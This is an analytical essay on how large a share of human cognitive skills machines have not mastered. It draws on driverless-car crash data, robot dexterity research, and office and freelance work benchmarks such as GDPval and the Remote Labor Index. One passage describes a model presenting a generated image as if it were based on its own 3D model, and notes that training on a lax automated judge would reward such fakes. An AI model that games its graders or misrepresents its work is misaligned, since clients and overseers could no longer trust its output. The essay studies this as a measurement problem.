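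Crash counts also miss dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after Waymo cars passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came later. Although the query is not a finding of fault, these incidents can't be blamed on changing conditions, because the rule about school buses is fixed and every learner driver has to know it.

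### Did maps make the world stable?

This result partly supports Gigerenzer. He expected Level 4 cars to work but not Level 5 cars, and no Level 5 car exists. A mapped city without snow is more stable than the world's roads as a whole.

He also said that such cars would need people to become more predictable, and the notes to his interview with El Podcast mention redesigning cities for robotaxis. Waymo's cars drive in ordinary traffic, in cities that nobody has rebuilt for them. A map shows where the kerb is, but not when a child will run out from behind a van. One of the largest reductions in crashes came at intersections, where much depends on what other people do. The human drivers in the comparison drove in the same cities, so they faced much the same traffic, and many of them presumably knew the streets well.

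Gigerenzer, in *How to stay smart in a smart world*, says that self-driving cars are subject to the "Russian tank fallacy", named after a story about a neural network meant to recognise tanks that instead learned an incidental feature of the photographs. Waymo's move to new cities is a further test, because if its software had learned incidental features of Phoenix, where its public service began, it should have done badly elsewhere.

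| City | Waymo (injury crashes per million miles) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate varies less from city to city than the human rate, although differences in how often people report crashes could account for some of the human variation. Waymo maps its streets in advance, so these figures don't show how well its cars would handle an unknown road in a blizzard. People are still far more versatile drivers, since anyone with a licence can rent a car in a strange town and drive it, but they crash more often than Waymo's cars on the streets where both drive.

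Driving therefore meets the "great deal of data" condition in the usable version of the claim, but it meets the stability condition only if ordinary city traffic counts as stable. Waymo points out that at its scale, surprises such as a driver running a red light happen regularly. A fleet that shares what it learns can get regular experience of events that one person meets only a few times in a lifetime.

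### Why touch is hard to record

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that the methods that succeeded with speech and images won't teach robots manual dexterity. Brooks has designed robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also runs a company whose wheeled warehouse robots compete with humanoid ones for investment, so he isn't neutral.

He argues that machine learning has never worked on raw data alone. Speech systems typically cut a recording into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands before any learning starts. Engineers knew what to preserve because they had spent a century sending voices down telephone lines. Cameras and writing provided a similar foundation for images and language. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back.

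A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles several matches and takes four times as long.

Robots mostly learn without any of this information. In teleoperation, a person moves a copy of the robot's arms, or wears a headset and holds controllers, and the robot follows. The person repeats a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and developers train a neural network to imitate the movements. This method is good enough for folding towels, but Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on its drawbacks: the operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch, can do little with its fingers except open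 and close them, and is accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres.

Video is much cheaper to collect. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts, and the robot company Figure also plans to train on footage of people doing everyday tasks. But video shows where the fingers go, not how hard they press. Simulation lets a robot practise without breaking anything, although *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) cautions that simulators still get some of the physics and appearance of objects wrong.

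Brooks suspects that developers are also teaching robots the wrong thing. Most train a policy, which converts the robot's current sensor readings directly into its next movement, but people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He thinks profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

### Can a robot learn without touch?

One of Brooks's readers objected that language models learned to write well without any senses, which sceptics had thought impossible, so enough video might produce dexterity. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) similarly argues that physical intuition could in theory be learned without a body, though having one makes it much easier. But the reader acknowledged that the comparison is weakened by the fact that language models had the whole internet to learn from, while there is no dataset of that size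 for manual skills.

Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He said that nobody who lacks touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

He is probably right about the bag, but the match videos also support his critics. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. A robot that took 28 seconds to light a match would be slow, but it could make up some of the lost time by working all night.

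Brooks's case is also narrower than his title suggests. He told another reader that he did not object to adding other sensors, only to the belief that ordinary cameras are enough. He describes a promising device from MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers control the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors, so the recording links each movement to what the robot hand touched. If such devices become cheap, his argument becomes a forecast of how long the work will take.

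### What robots could do in 2026

The best results on real robots come from tests that developers ran on their own models. *WLA$^3$* (2026) trained a robot on demonstrations of six tasks, then changed the lighting, the background and the position of the objects. The robot succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with about 66% for a rival model called π0.5, though the tasks were not new to either model.

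Robots can improve through practice as well as imitation. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. In unfamiliar conditions, it succeeded in 8 of 25 attempts after learning from demonstrations and in 17 of 25 after further training by trial and error.

Simulated tests, which can vary many more conditions, are less encouraging. In *X2Real* (2026), also by a robot-model developer, the developer's model scored 53.9% in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. *WorldEdge* (2026) tested robot models in simulated houses and counted a task as done only if everything was still in place two seconds after the robot let go. None of the five learned models completed any task.

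*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot programs on 32 simulated tasks, using layouts that had not been used to choose the original program. The table shows success rates for some of the tasks before and after a round of improvement.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
| Fold clothes | 41% | 59% |
| Plug in a charger | 11% | 23% |
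| Insert a key | 0% | 18% |
| Pack objects into a box | 2% | 7% |

The tasks with keys and chargers fit Brooks's view that fine contact is the difficulty, but the tasks with screws and boxes don't. Simulated screws may also tolerate more error than real ones.

### Data, hardware or algorithms

Remote control offers a rough test of what a robot lacks. If a person can do a job by controlling the robot, its hands are good enough for that job. Operators can fold shirts this way, so a robot that can't fold one in an unfamiliar bedroom has a problem with its training or its software. But if an operator can't find a key at the bottom of a bag using the robot's hand, recording more attempts won't help, because the hand doesn't sense the information the robot would need to learn from.

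Hardware is therefore the first obstacle for tasks that depend on touch. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, and Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. But hardware can't explain the failures in simulated houses, since simulated fingers don't wear out. Better software greatly improved the results with the simulated bowls, and trial and error did the same with the real carrots. Both gains suggest that known kinds of method can still improve, and neither gives any sign of a human skill that a machine could never learn.

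For most household jobs, robots probably lack training data more than anything else. People need fewer examples to learn a task, and this advantage is bigger here than in chess or mathematics because a robot can't unload a dishwasher 20 million times in an afternoon. Simulation is faster but less realistic. Carmakers and taxi companies could collect driving data while a person drove the car properly. A household robot that breaks the plates does no useful work while it learns, so someone has to pay for its practice.

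## How large a share of human cognitive skills is left

The claim that a *significant share* of human cognitive skills offer machines no advantage depends on how we count skills. A robot that can't unload a dishwasher has failed at one skill, or at four if we separately count finding the plates, gripping them, noticing that one is still dirty and remembering which cupboard they go in. No fact about robots or dishwashers determines which count is right. Two people who agree about everything machines can do may therefore still disagree about the claim because they divide up human skills differently.

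Estimates of the share may also weight the items differently. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI systems 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly as paid freelance work. The best system, Manus, completed six acceptably, or 2.5%. Those six were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the work by price ($1,720 out of $143,991). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects each, but Sonnet's five were worth about 50% more than Grok's.

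The share also depends on how well a machine has to do. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, experts compare a machine's work with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. That leaves people 26% of the tasks if machines only have to match professionals, and 40% if machines have to beat them, which is what having an advantage means. The model would presumably have won more often against average workers, and it could only have tied or lost against the best possible performance.

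Because the claim is about advantage, it also counts as "left" those skills with no room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses. Most people who ask what is left for humans mean only the skills at which people are still better than machines.

### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a social worker spends 40 hours on each family's case, divided among ten tasks. Nine of them, such as reading the file, checking which benefits the family can get and writing the report, take two hours each. The tenth, visiting the home and judging whether the children are safe, takes 22 hours over several weeks. A machine can do the first nine as well as she can, but it can't do the tenth.

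With equal weights, the machine can do 90% of the job. Weighted by hours, it can do 18 hours out of 40, or 45%. If the report depends on what she saw in the house, the machine can't finish any case alone. With its help, she could finish a case in 22 hours and take on 1.8 times as many cases, or about 1.5 times as many if she had to spend five hours per case checking its work.

None of these figures is a share of skills. The nine tasks may all depend on the same skill, reading documents and writing clearly. If so, the machine has one of the job's two main skills, even though it can do nine of the ten tasks. A task list makes a machine look versatile if it splits the paperwork into many tasks and counts everything that happens in the family's kitchen as one.

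### Jobs that looked safe

Economists first estimated the share of cognitive skills left to humans by sorting tasks, without testing any machines on them. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane divided work into routine and non-routine tasks, and their non-routine examples included medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading people and driving a truck. Since then, language models have out-argued champion debaters in typed conversations, and driverless taxis have crashed less often than human drivers on the same city streets.

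In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. A statistical model then extended these judgements to 702 occupations, using measures of three "bottlenecks" to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Jobs that required manual dexterity, originality or persuasion looked fairly safe.

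Machines have made the least progress on manual dexterity, but they can already persuade people in typed conversation. Originality alone no longer protects a task from automation, since a machine proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that was new to specialists. But a skill can be automated in one setting and not in another, and nobody has shown a machine persuading a jury in a courtroom.

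Ten years after Frey and Osborne's study, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues rated how exposed jobs were to language models. They called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes a person without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

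A person may still have to do up to half of a task rated as exposed to AI, although exposure ratings are often quoted as shares of work that AI can do. People and GPT-4 assigned the ratings without testing any machine on the tasks. The ratings can help identify work that might change, but they don't measure whether machines do it better than people.

### A test of office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had AI models attempt work tasks instead of relying on ratings of whether they could do them. It drew on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it took about five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field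 reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabeled human and machine versions, spending over an hour on each comparison. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

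The best model at the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals on 47.6% of these tasks. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models and ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in late November 2026. It compares models only with one another, so it can't show how much of the work people still do better.

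GDPval simplifies office work by excluding tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues, and by putting everything a worker needs to know into the instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The main scores hardly measure the ability to decide what needs doing, though a senior professional may spend much of her time on that.

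The scores are too low in one respect, because work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. When experts reviewed the work GPT-5 had lost with, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

Somebody has to read the work to find out which kind it is, and this uses up much of the time saved. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes per task, while a professional took 404. But an expert needed 109 minutes to check the result, and would have had to do the task herself in the 61% of cases where it fell short. The expected time was

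4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

a saving of only 11%. If a model succeeds on 85% of tasks and checking takes just as long, the total falls to about 174 minutes. Most of the benefit thus comes late, when the machine is already good enough that people seldom have to redo its work.

### The same model on freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected their projects mainly by buying old work from freelancers on Upwork. They excluded physical work, teamwork, anything that required talking to the client, and products that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser. Each project includes the brief, any files the freelancer received and the finished product. The projects took people 29 hours on average. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version as at least as good as the professional's.

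The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Some of the rise may come from an improved setup, which gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, doesn't yet include GPT-6 or the later versions of Fable.

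| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, animations, floor plans, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score in 2026 | 84.9% | 15.8% |

Professionals are still ahead of GPT-5.5 on about 15% of one list and 94% of the other. Both scores count work that is at least as good as a professional's, so a different standard doesn't explain the difference.

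The length of the projects seems a more likely reason, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. Within the Remote Labor Index, however, models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. They could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons, which rank tasks by how long people need to do them, work much better for software than for this mix of projects.

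Poor preparation explains some of the early results. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the organisers had extended the time limit and improved the software.

The biggest difference is probably what the worker has to produce. GDPval's tasks mostly end in text or office files. Many Remote Labor Index tasks call for something to look at or listen to, partly because its evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. Other systems delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, or houses that changed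 shape from one view to the next. The early successes were mainly in audio editing, simple images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

These failures give the claim some support, because visual projects lack an easy and reliable scoring rule. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its ratings of older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the true figure. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file can't detect that the bathroom picture is a fake, so training a model on that judge's ratings would reward fakes.

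The lack of a scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, because machines do well on GDPval's reports and slides, which have no answer key either. Machines have had far more text to learn from than records of how designers build 3D models, and the earlier perception tests suggest they also lose visual detail that designers need. The share of projects machines can complete rose sixfold in nine months, so it is risky to assume that the remaining 84% will continue to need humans.

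### Radiologists who kept their jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because machines would do better within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan notes that forecasters expect radiology to keep growing for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that jobs may not be "mere bundles of tasks".

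A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested AI on one of a radiologist's tasks, reading mammograms. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. For half of the women, two radiologists read each set of images, as is usual in Sweden. For the others, software scored the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and most women with low scores had their images read by only one radiologist.

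Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial shows that software can take over much of the second reader's work while the results improve. It doesn't show that the software alone is better than a radiologist, because a radiologist still looked at every image. Reading mammograms also suits machines because there are huge archives of past images and, eventually, a fairly reliable answer about who had cancer. A hospital could use the time saved to employ fewer radiologists, screen more women or shorten the wait for other scans, so employment figures will be a poor measure of whether software or radiologists read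 mammograms better.

Narayanan's objection could mean that jobs last for reasons unrelated to skill, such as growing demand, the law, or a patient's wish to have someone answerable for the diagnosis. In that case it is a good reason not to predict unemployment from task lists, but it doesn't support the claim. If nobody can name anything radiologists do better than machines, their still having jobs isn't evidence of a remaining skill.

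It could also mean that a job requires seeing which task matters now and how one task affects another, a skill that no task list includes. This would support the claim, and GPT-5's trouble with the shortened instructions is modest evidence that such a skill exists. But GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and nothing about the result suggests a permanent limit.

The list also changes while researchers are measuring it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that clients were combining skills in new ways. In the past, people whose work was taken over by machines could move to new tasks. When electronic calculators replaced the clerks who did sums for a living, the clerks could retrain for work that a calculator couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because a system with general skills could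 learn the new tasks too.

### Abilities that don't fit a human scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think the search for a single figure is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and nobody has a neutral way to list or weight them. One formula might give a machine an overall intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different number.

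Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that we don't find in people. A machine may prove a famous conjecture but fail to follow a line across a picture, which we would expect anyone capable of the proof to manage. We therefore can't place it on a single scale from below human to above human. People don't consider themselves stupid for falling for optical illusions. Similarly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a machine is far behind us overall, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it is ahead.

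This is a strong argument against a single correct share, but a share can still be useful. A hospital can list the tasks it pays for, weight them by cost and calculate what share a machine does well. The weights matter only while the results are mixed. If a machine beat people at every task, any weights would give the same answer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as our brains are built differently from AI. This gives the claim little support, because a few advantages may not amount to a significant share of human cognitive skills, and because the prediction is based on how minds are built rather than on whether a task has plenty of data or many options.

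### What people can do and what we want them to do

Workplace experts are often more confident about which skills will last. ABC News' *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026) quotes Maria Flynn, who runs a workforce development nonprofit. Her list includes building relationships, resolving conflicts, motivating people and ethical judgement. The article adds empathy and reading body language.

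Measurements support parts of this list better than others. Most models that researchers tested on silent video did very badly, so reading body language may well have been a human strength at the time. Empathy has weaker support, at least in writing, since readers have rated AI's comforting messages above those of trained crisis responders. Settling a feud between colleagues or keeping a team's morale up for a year would be much harder to test. Until someone tests these skills, an expert's belief that people are better at them is a guess, perhaps a good one, and experts have made the same guess about persuasion before.

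Some of the examples in the article concern preference more than ability. Marco Iansiti, a professor at Harvard Business School, remembers a nurse who was "like the godsend" when he was ill in hospital, and says he would not have let a robot do the same thing. His reason was that he wanted a person, not that he had compared the nurse with a robot and found the robot worse.

Researchers can test whether a machine lacks a skill or people simply prefer a human by hiding who did the work. If people rate the machine's work lower without knowing its source, the machine lacks something. If the ratings fall only after people learn the source, they prefer a human. Comforting messages show the second pattern, as most people feel less heard once they learn that a machine wrote to them. Researchers can't run this experiment as cleanly in nursing, because patients can see who is caring for them.

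Iansiti also says that the trust between a salesperson and customers of ten years is hard to transfer to AI. It would be just as hard to transfer to a new human colleague, however skilled, because the salesperson's advantage comes from a shared history with those customers. Some of what the salesperson knows about them may already be in the company's database.

Preferences like these could protect many jobs, perhaps more than any gap in ability between humans and machines does, and they can persist after machines close that gap. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for decades, but people still pay to watch grandmasters.
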